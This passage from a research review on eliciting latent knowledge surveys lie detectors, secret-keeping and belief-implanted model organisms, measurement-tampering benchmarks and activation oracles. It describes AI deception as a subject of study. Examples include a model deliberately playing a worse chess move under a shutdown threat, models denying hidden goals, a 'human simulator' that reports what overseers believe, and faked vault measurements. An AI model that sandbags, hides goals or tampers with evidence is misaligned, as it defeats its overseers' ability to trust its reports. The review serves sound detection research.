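This censorship is a more natural secret than "gold", but the knowledge behind it is further from what ELK concerns. The models presumably read stated facts about the Tiananmen protests during training and then learned to withhold or deny them. Plain-text completion also leaves it unclear whose beliefs the model reports. The prompt has the model write what an unbiased AI would say, and the marking relies on an uncensored model's facts. A model that reported its own beliefs would score the same as one that imitated a well-informed outsider. In the SmartVault those two answers would differ, because no outsider knows about the tampering.

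### Lies defined by a neutral answer

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models to train lie detectors. They asked a question neutrally and treated the answer as the model's belief, then asked again with some pressure to answer differently. If the new answer contradicted the old one, GPT-5 reviewed it as a candidate lie, with access to the correct answer. In one example, a model found the best move in a chess position but played a worse one after it was threatened with shutdown in its instructions for playing too well.

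They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. They measured success by the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the kinds of lie included in training, this chance rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. As with the censored models, detection worked better when the question was about another AI's answer than when it was "Did you lie?"

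This definition of a lie assumes that the model can state what it knows, because its answers are the only evidence of what it believes. Suppose someone asks the collision-avoiding drone whether there is a wall ahead. It says "no", with or without pressure, because it has never connected its steering with the word "wall". The two answers agree, so by this definition it hasn't lied, even though it is steering around the wall as it answers. A human simulator in the SmartVault would also pass. After an undetected theft, it says that the diamond is safe when asked neutrally, and pressure to reassure the owner gives it no reason to change its answer. The definition compares two of the model's answers, whereas ELK requires comparing what the model says with the information it uses.

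The definition can also label a failure to translate as a lie. In some examples, earlier questions teach the model that starred options are correct, and then a star marks a wrong option. The model picks it and justifies the choice from the subject of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues count this as a lie about its reasoning, but they acknowledge that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice, in which case the model is hiding nothing. They didn't test this inside the model. The labels are also uncertain because about a quarter of them changed in a review meant to remove borderline cases, and because a model that plays a character may temporarily believe what the character says.

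Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept neutral questioning as evidence of a belief but don't require it. They also accept clear evidence earlier in the conversation, or good performance on training data that the model could predict well only by taking on the belief. This last criterion is much closer to what ELK needs. By that standard, a Taboo model believes that its word is "gold" even if it never says so, and the SmartVault's predictor could count as believing that a theft took place.

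Hopkins and colleagues tested probes on two models that deny having the same hidden goal, although only one of them has it. The transcripts look alike, so nobody could find the lie by reading them, but a probe distinguished the lying denials from the honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on their measure. The result is more striking because the probe had learned mainly from falsehoods that contradict something earlier in a conversation. Still, each transcript put the goal into words, and the researchers knew which model had it. Someone applying the same criterion to the SmartVault would have to show that the predictor couldn't forecast the footage without representing the theft. They would then need a separate reason to think that a probe trained on false sentences responds to that representation and not to what the overseer believes.

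## How implanting a fact can distort the result

Training a secret into a model can leave traces, and a technique that seems to find the secret may only be detecting those traces. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the Taboo and user-gender models without any unrelated chat. This biased the models' activations towards what they were hiding and, according to a footnote in the current version, made white-box techniques "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. The researchers added unrelated chat to correct this.

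This problem is separate from whether the secret resembles the knowledge in ELK, because Taboo's secret was an ordinary English word in both versions. Even a researcher who only wants to know whether overseers can uncover stated facts needs the implanted fact to be about as hard to find as one the model learned normally.

### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain how such marks arise. They studied 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw or secret. All had undergone narrow fine-tuning, or training on data about a single subject. Six were Taboo models, and 20 had learned false facts from invented documents.

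The method compares each model with the version that existed before the narrow training. Both read the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which have nothing to do with the secret. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers subtract one model's activations from the other's and average the result:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

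Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$, taken from a middle layer. This average contains a lot about the subject of the narrow training, though it should contain little if the training had affected only how the model handles that subject. For a model trained on false baking advice, converting the average into words produced "Culinary". The researchers also steered this model by adding a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to its activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began something like a cake recipe.

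They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information from the activations did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a network that represents cakes all the time will predict those documents slightly better, and nothing in the training discourages it from doing the same on other texts. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing part of each activation with the original model's:

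$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

$P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. Replacing the part along $\bar{\delta}$ made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing other directions harmed it similarly.

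Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent could reliably identify even the general subject, but one model also learned the false facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A technique that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on one that learned the same fact among millions of others.

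The comparison also needs an earlier model that lacks the knowledge. Researchers who implant a secret always have such a model, and the traces remained readable even when they compared the tuned model with a version from before its chat training. The SmartVault's owner may not have one, because the predictor learned about tampering in the same training that taught it to forecast the footage.

Implanting a fact can also leave marks in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes tests on AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models had been trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. They mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional makers in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although the prompts hadn't. Of 300 such mentions checked, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the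 model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour just by sampling text from the model.

Arcadia Alignment also found that the models followed instructions less well and that some produced broken reasoning. This evidence is more disputed. One of the AuditBench developers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow some instructions less precisely, but accepted that the hidden behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be in a good test of auditing.

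### One behaviour, seven ways of training it

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing in other data is enough to fix the problems of narrow training. It trained the same harmless habits into small models in several ways. The table shows how often the habits appeared in OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training, across methods |
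|---|---|---|
| Giving false advice about baking cakes | 3% | 23–31% |
| Favouring Italian dishes when discussing food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Bringing up submarines in military discussions | 21% | 75–81% |

Six of the seven methods add a separate stage of training to a finished model. The training data can be conversations that show the habit, documents that describe it indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it, which are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each kind of data is used either alone or mixed in equal parts with unrelated material. For the seventh method, the researchers instead altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs in OLMo's own preference training, so the model learned the habit along with everything else in that stage.

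They adjusted the amount and speed of training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a technique might score better on one version because the habit was stronger. They then looked for the habits with activation oracles, the logit lens, steering and sparse autoencoders. Among scores high enough to distinguish from noise, the most readable version of a habit scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the least readable.

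The ranking of training methods by how easy the resulting models were to read changed with the habit and the technique, so nobody could have predicted which version would be easiest. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma 3, the ranking was similar in two of four comparisons and substantially different in the other two. Using a language model to rewrite the training data for the submarine habit made that habit consistently harder to find. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, but the researchers checked this only on the baking advice, which was hard to detect anyway.

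Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably help. It made the habit harder for activation oracles to find in four cases and easier in two, even though the researchers used far more of it than Minder and colleagues had needed. The integrated method was more consistent, producing the least or second-least readable models for essentially every habit, with both oracles and steering. Because this method is the closest to how a model would pick up a habit in ordinary development, the result suggests that the usual experiments are too easy. In their summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers caution that the integrated method doesn't fully solve the problem and that no single model's result means much on its own.

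These models were very small and weren't trained to conceal their habits, so the figures can't be applied directly to Taboo. But the Taboo results come from one recipe used on three words, and a different recipe might well change how far activation oracles outperform the earlier white-box techniques. Matching the frequency of a habit also may not remove every difference between versions, and the researchers suspect that theirs still behave differently in ways they didn't measure.

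### Damage to the rest of the model

One such difference is how much of the original model survives. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for a purpose-trained model. It should show the intended behaviour when it ought to and not otherwise. It should keep its general abilities, which they measure with tests of factual knowledge and chat quality. Its outputs should also look natural, so that a judge can't tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and the training subject can't be identified from its activations on unrelated text.

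They surveyed eleven earlier studies to see which of these things each had measured. All eleven reported how often the model showed the behaviour, but none fully reported chat quality. Cywiński and colleagues also partly covered the naturalness of activations, while Szablewski and colleagues reported only the behaviour. A gap in the survey means that nobody had published the measurement, not that a model would fail.

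Some models did badly when Wang and colleagues took the measurements themselves. One released set contained models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their training had rewarded answering only "yes" or "no", and one model gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who learned nothing from that model might conclude that it was good at hiding its rule, when it had actually lost some of its ability to converse. Retraining 80 of these models with DPO restored much of their chat quality and natural reasoning.

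In 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So implanting a fact can make it harder to find as well as easier. The strong suppression of the English word in Taboo may be another example of this problem.

The pattern is not uniform. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to be biased by a patient's race, gender or age. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and they don't show how to correct an auditor's score.

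Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, which seems to contradict Minder and colleagues. In all six comparisons on the medical models, mixing made the written reasoning less natural, for instance by filling it with bullet points in the style of the chat data. Mixing was also unnecessary, because the activations of the unmixed models revealed almost nothing about the bias. Minder and colleagues' models had learned from thousands of documents on one subject, while the medical models had also seen cases where the bias should not appear. Researchers can reconcile the two findings by checking for a trace first and mixing in other data only if they find one.

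As an alternative, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the finished model part of the way back to the original by averaging their weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

In one model with an age bias, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before. Medical accuracy, which started at 82% of the original model's, continued to recover as $q$ fell further and reached 97%. But at 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare for the model to be useful.

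### Whether the model believes the fact

A model can also show the right behaviour without believing the implanted fact the way it believes other facts. If it has only learned to repeat a sentence, getting it to produce that sentence doesn't elicit a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth" by testing whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it knows.

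One false fact the researchers implanted is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and account for it when it estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

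Researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. Putting it in the prompt made the model use it, but the model often gave it up under pressure. Editing the weights directly, one short claim at a time, worked poorly throughout. The most successful method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that described a world in which the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Models trained this way usually defended the fact, even when they reasoned for longer.

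The plausibility of the implanted fact made a large difference. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in physics problems, but correctly identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say what an honest answer from that model would be, or which answer an elicitation method should get credit for.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true, even when the falsehood was only in the prompt and the model would abandon it under pressure. Passing such a probe is therefore weak evidence of belief. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, and included 20 true facts it already knew. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this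 for each fact. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about plausible earlier events.

This is reassuring for secrets such as Taboo's word, which contradict nothing the model already knew, although the Taboo model learned its word from a few hundred conversations, not 40,000 documents. The result is less reassuring for lie detection because, as Slocum and colleagues note, a probe might tell an implanted falsehood from a truth without the model disbelieving it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded to how normal a statement seemed. The implanted true facts were meant to stop the probe from succeeding merely by recognising invented material, and without them it caught more of the plausible falsehoods.

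### What a good control looks like

Those implanted true facts are a good model for a control because they show the effects of the training but lack the property the probe is supposed to detect. Taboo's control, a comparison with the original Gemma, is weaker because it can't separate the secret from a general bias towards gold.

Researchers could check whether a technique detects the secret or just the subject of the training by building a twin of the Taboo model. They would train the twin on just as many conversations about gold and the same amount of unrelated chat, but with no game and no secret to keep. If the technique identified "gold" as the twin's secret just as readily, it would be detecting the subject of the training. They could also apply the technique while the Taboo model processes text about the weather. If the word still came up, the technique wouldn't depend on the model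 using its secret.

The experiment should use several training methods, preferably including one that mixes the secret into the model's ordinary training. The resulting models should give equally good hints and still hold a normal conversation. Censored models are a useful comparison because no researcher implanted their secrets, although what they know is harder to establish.

These controls would make the success rate a more trustworthy measure of disclosure. They wouldn't bring the experiment closer to the translation problem in ELK, because a Taboo model without artificial traces would still be hiding a word that Gemma could write before the game began. They also wouldn't help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because no control on the training makes the overseer believe something false about the answer.

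Better implanting may even move an experiment further from ELK. The method that produced the deepest beliefs stated the fact in words across thousands of different documents. By contrast, nobody implanted the knowledge of the wall in the drone that has learned only to avoid collisions, so there are no marks of implanting to control for, but the translation problem remains.

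## Tests on knowledge that a model's teachers cannot check

Models learn many things in ordinary training that nobody set out to teach them, so studying how a model reports what it knows doesn't require implanting knowledge. Researchers can train a model to report part of what it already knows, then test whether it also reports the rest. The trainers play an overseer who can't check the remaining answers, while the researchers keep an independent way to mark them.

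### Questions about tone

Christiano proposed a test of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, which is the source of the earlier example about a French writer's tone. The test starts with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text without seeing a large collection of translations. People fine-tune it to answer English questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and its definitions in a dictionary, but in the experiment they have no way to judge tone. So training rewards the model for correctly explaining what *défendre* means in a sentence, but never for recognizing whether the writer is angry or sad. After training, bilingual speakers mark its answers about tone.

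Christiano drew this as a grid, with a column for each kind of knowledge and a row for each thing the model does with it. "Trained" means training has selected the model for doing that thing.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Unknown |

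The experiment tests whether a model trained for the other eight cells also learns the ninth. Christiano's first version of the grid had no middle row, and he guessed that the experiment would fail without one. People who can't assess tone still know what sort of answer they want. If they ask whether the writer is angry or sad, a reply that *en colère* means "angry" doesn't answer the question. A reply that the word *fin* suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, and they can reward it without knowing whether it is true. As Christiano and a commenter agreed, such training also gives the model some information about how to put tone into words. People could also penalise answers that conflict with the literal meaning of the sentence, or that describe the same construction inconsistently in different contexts.

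This leaves models that tell the truth about tone and models that make up convincing answers. Christiano hopes that a model that has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions will most easily learn to tell the truth about everything. But a human simulator fits the eight trained cells equally well, because people already believe the truth about grammar and definitions, and they reward plausible answers about tone. Christiano calls this failure the "instrumental policy" and didn't expect it from models like GPT-3, which he thought would fail in more mundane ways first. Current models are much better at predicting what people think, so his reason for setting it aside has probably weakened.

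Christiano wanted only three to five categories, although machine learning usually works better with a thousand varied ones, because he thinks the real problem involves only a few large jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on the hardest they never get the right answer. An overseer has to get from the first three groups to the last. Experimenters could also hold out a language, by training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or a level of difficulty, by training on sentences for schoolchildren and testing on sentences for university students. To tell whether a model failed to generalise or the category was just hard, they could compare it with a model that had trained on that category.

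The French experiment tests generalisation, because the model has to be accurate even on answers that nobody rewarded. It also tests translation, because the model has to connect its representation of tone with words like "sad". Christiano's biggest worry is that the language model has already seen something very like the right behaviour in its pretraining text, which contains plenty of honest discussion of French sentences and presumably very little convincing nonsense about them. Honesty might therefore be easier to learn here than on questions that no person has ever answered.

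A game would be a more convincing test than French. The model would learn to play Go and, separately, to answer questions in English. People would then fine-tune it on some kinds of questions about Go, such as whether a group of stones is alive or which piece breaks a ladder, and hold out another kind, such as which of several shapes is stronger. People have written about Go too, so Christiano's cleanest case is a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft and explains what is happening without ever having read about the game. He still thought French was a sensible place to start, because he put the chance of a strong positive result with French at only about 50%.

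An undated post, *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, uses knowledge of a similar kind. Language models can often infer a blogger's gender from prose, and a public collection of blogs records the bloggers' true genders. With the best elicitation, the model gets about 80% of paired comparisons right. The experiment uses the gap between what a model can infer and what it says as a training signal, to test whether dishonesty about bloggers generalises to unrelated subjects. It involves little translation because the answer is one of two familiar words, even if the cues may be hard to describe.

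### Learning from a weaker teacher

Christiano's worry about pretraining also applies to the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues ran them on models from the GPT-4 family, using 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer. On the language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half the gap between their teacher's performance and their own ceiling. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller. When predicting preferences, they usually recovered about 10%. The preference result is the most worrying for oversight, because developers use models of people's preferences to train assistants.

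A simple change to the training helped a lot on the language tasks. Instead of training the student to match the teacher's label exactly, Burns and colleagues trained it towards a mixture of the label and its own opinion:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the teacher gives to "true", and $\hat{s}$ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "false", the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer, "false". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, training on these targets raised the median share of the gap that was recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

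These experiments test generalisation, and they closely resemble ELK in one respect. The teacher makes mistakes, so a student that learns to predict the teacher will answer differently from one that learns the task. Students did imitate their teachers to some extent. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell during the first pass through the data. But larger students copied their teacher's errors less than smaller ones.

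Burns and colleagues caution that this seemingly encouraging result may not carry over to future models. Their large models were not pretrained to imitate small models and may have lacked the features needed to do it well. Future models will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones. Simulating the overseer could then be much easier for them to learn than simulating a small model was for GPT-4. In that case, rewarding confidence may not help. After an undetected theft, a human simulator in the SmartVault could answer "yes, the diamond is there" with complete confidence, because it is confident about what the overseer believes.

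The language tasks involve very little translation. They include simple science questions, and the pretraining text very probably contained similar questions with answers. The chess results have the same problem, because that text included games between players rated 1800 or higher, written in the notation the puzzles use. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their results too optimistic. A weak teacher may only need to elicit an ability that the student already learned from human examples.

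One of their smaller chess experiments resembles Christiano's design more closely. They trained models on easy puzzles with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The training improved average performance across all puzzles, but not performance on the hard ones. The models could already solve some hard puzzles by continuing the moves, as they had in pretraining, so there may have been little left for the training to elicit.

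To avoid leakage, they also used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The students had never seen a category label before, yet they did considerably better than AlexNet, so pretraining on human answers can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalisation. This version also involves some translation, because the students had to connect their own visual features with people's categories. But AlexNet supplied labels, however unreliable, for the task the researchers tested them on, whereas Christiano's teachers supply no answers about tone that they know to be right.

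### Mistakes that follow a name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models to make systematic errors on cue, using each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answers are correct when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a mistaken rule when it contains "Bob". For addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. For questions about capitals, he assumes that a region's largest city is its capital.

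The reporter in this experiment is a linear probe, which Mallen and colleagues trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested on the hardest quarter, using Bob's. They measured how often the probe ranked a true statement above a false one. The best probes scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were not harder than the training questions.

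In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to detect either. Bob's prompts separate the two. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. An overseer would therefore need to pick the right layer without correct answers for Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. An overseer could apply this rule.

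They also tried two methods that learn mainly from consistency, by looking for a direction in the activations that separates a statement from its negation. These methods should have an advantage in ELK because they can learn from questions that nobody can answer. Both recovered 54% of the difference when they learned from Alice's easy questions. The figures fell to 15% and 36% when the methods learned from all the questions, including Bob's uncheckable ones.

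Mallen and colleagues also built a detector for cases where an overseer only needs a warning, as is sometimes true. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and the detector flagged any question whose pattern of outputs was far from the usual one. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of up to 0.95. The detector was probably not just reacting to Bob's name, because it did worse on the sets where training had barely changed the model's answers.

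Quirky models test generalisation from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful contexts to untruthful ones, but they hardly test translation. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to both easy and hard questions whenever Alice's name appeared, so the model was trained extensively to connect its knowledge with the word "True". The knowledge is partly ordinary, but its connection to the answer is as artificial as it is in Taboo.

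The test is also easier than ELK because Alice's training examples include questions that Bob gets wrong, such as whether 23 + 45 = 78. A probe that always reported Bob's opinion would fail during training. In the SmartVault, every training label agrees with what the overseer believes, so the human simulator never fails during training. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A model could use a single mechanism for all questions, and that mechanism could depart from the truth only on questions that nobody can supervise. They leave that case to later work.

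Later projects have tended to use the quirky models rather than revise them. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as one of three benchmarks for a method based on sparse autoencoders. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites them as evidence that models hold correct answers they don't give, but replaces the external probe with a second persona trained inside the model, in the hope that this persona can use the model's internal states directly.

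### When the evidence is faked

The closest imitation of the SmartVault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each carry out several actions on the list, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and other lines overwrite the shine and the description, so all three measurements look fine even though the diamond is gone.

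The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements for every program, including those with tampering. The overseer knows the truth only for a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements are always right. The task is to find a detector, without true labels for the harder programs, that scores programs higher when the diamond is there than when the evidence is faked.

This experiment meets the condition that quirky models fail to meet. Its human simulator is a detector that only predicts whether all the measurements will look good. Such a detector gets every trusted program right but can't tell a diamond from a good fake. The model has to follow the code to predict the measurements, so keeping track of the diamond would help it. Roger and colleagues concede that no simple test can confirm that it does this. A probe trained on the true labels can show only that the information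 is present.

Their other datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | The truth | What the measurements cover | Success without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Hardness, shine and printed description | Four methods clearly beat simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether it makes the money | The bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | One method led, but was far from perfect |
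| Edited texts | Whether the text met a certain condition before editing | Features of the edited text | One method clearly beat simple ones |
| Programs written to a specification | Whether the program is correct | Results of test cases | No method clearly beat simple ones |

It is unclear exactly how well the methods did on the vault, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that four of the methods performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that none did.

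The result for the stories is a more direct warning about generalisation. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories, which were easy and correctly labelled, scored below 0.5 on the harder ones, so they tended to rank faked profits above real ones.

The best method for the stories and the edited texts relies on failed tampering. If a thief fakes the shine and the description but forgets the hardness, the measurements disagree, and the overseer knows something is wrong without knowing the truth. Researchers can train a probe on the model's activations in such cases, then use it to look for the same signs where the measurements all seem fine. Roger and colleagues argue that this may make detecting tampering notably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because failed attempts leave evidence. An AI that holds an unspoken belief about something else may leave none. The edited texts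 and the program tests contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why they were harder, although it is unclear whether the difficulty came from the methods or the datasets.

Measurement tampering tests generalisation well but translation only weakly, because "diamond" is a name in the code and the detector learns from the trusted programs how the vault's state corresponds to the overseer's answer. The tampering is also artificial. Researchers wrote 76 templates for the harder actions, and no AI learned to tamper or to avoid the detectors. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't rule out success here, because these methods use the model's activations and its predictions of the measurements as well as labels for its answers.

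### Chess ideas that people didn't have

In all these experiments, the answers are expressed in concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it can't have learned its concepts from human games or commentary. This removes pretraining leakage more thoroughly than Christiano's Go proposal, in which the same model also reads English.

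AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines from the same position, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that could explain the preference:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and the worse line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, favours directions that use few neurons. A variant for plans that avoid something reverses the inequality.

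Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept concepts that AlphaZero could teach to a weaker version of itself. They took an earlier version that chose AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

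Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward, and each improved. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

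In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This prepares a queen sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. Each step makes sense to a strong player, but Schut and colleagues struggled to say what this puzzle had in common with other puzzles for the same concept. They point out that any description in ordinary language will sound like existing ideas, because its words refer to existing ideas.

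This is the clearest test of translation between concepts in this group. Its modestly encouraging result suggests that an overseer can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody can define it. But the study tested only four grandmasters, and the lesson may also have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general, although players at that level do this anyway. The AI students improved more than a comparison group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. And since the first filter removed any concept AlphaZero couldn't teach to a weaker copy, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

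AlphaZero's concepts may be closer to ours than one would expect from a program that never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the program represents. If other systems are similar, a reporter could often use familiar concepts and would only sometimes need new ones.

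The grandmaster study covers the part of Christiano's Go proposal about unfamiliar concepts but not the part about truthful answers, so it doesn't test whether honest reporting generalises. AlphaZero doesn't answer questions, and nothing in its training gives it a reason to mislead the grandmasters. The grandmasters could also check what they learned by playing on from a move they doubted to see whether the advantage appeared, whereas the SmartVault's owner has no such check.

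### Oracles that describe activations

Activation oracles aim at translation into plain English. They have come up already as a way to catch secret-keeping models, but Karvonen and colleagues intended them to answer arbitrary questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$:

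$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added part as large as $h$, wherever it came from. Training used about a million examples, none of them from fine-tuned models like those in most of the tests.

Besides uncovering the three secrets, oracles could answer questions about a text's topic or language from a single activation, on seven datasets left out of their training. They could also take as input the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. For models trained to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, this typically let an auditing agent identify the subject of the bad advice, roughly as well as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

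The most relevant test for ELK uses 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on 500 short texts about each person, covering details such as their favourite food and board game. They gave the model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", passed its activations to an oracle, and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%.

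It is unclear how much any method could improve on those poor figures. The open models answered over 80% of direct questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts were asked as yes-or-no questions. Their activations may not contain this knowledge in any robust form. Other researchers had found that even linear probes reached only 25% on a similar dataset.

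The test used invented people to block a shortcut called text inversion, in which an oracle could recover the model's input text from its activations and answer from that text. The oracle's answers could then be correct without revealing anything a reader of the text wouldn't know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Text inversion is a small-scale version of the human simulator. Given activations from the SmartVault's predictor, an oracle that used it would recover the footage and report that the diamond is safe. The test with invented people guards against this by leaving the answer out of the text, so an observer would have to guess. In the SmartVault, though, the observer has strong evidence for the wrong answer. A harder test would use text that misleads a reader but not the model, as shown by the model's own predictions.

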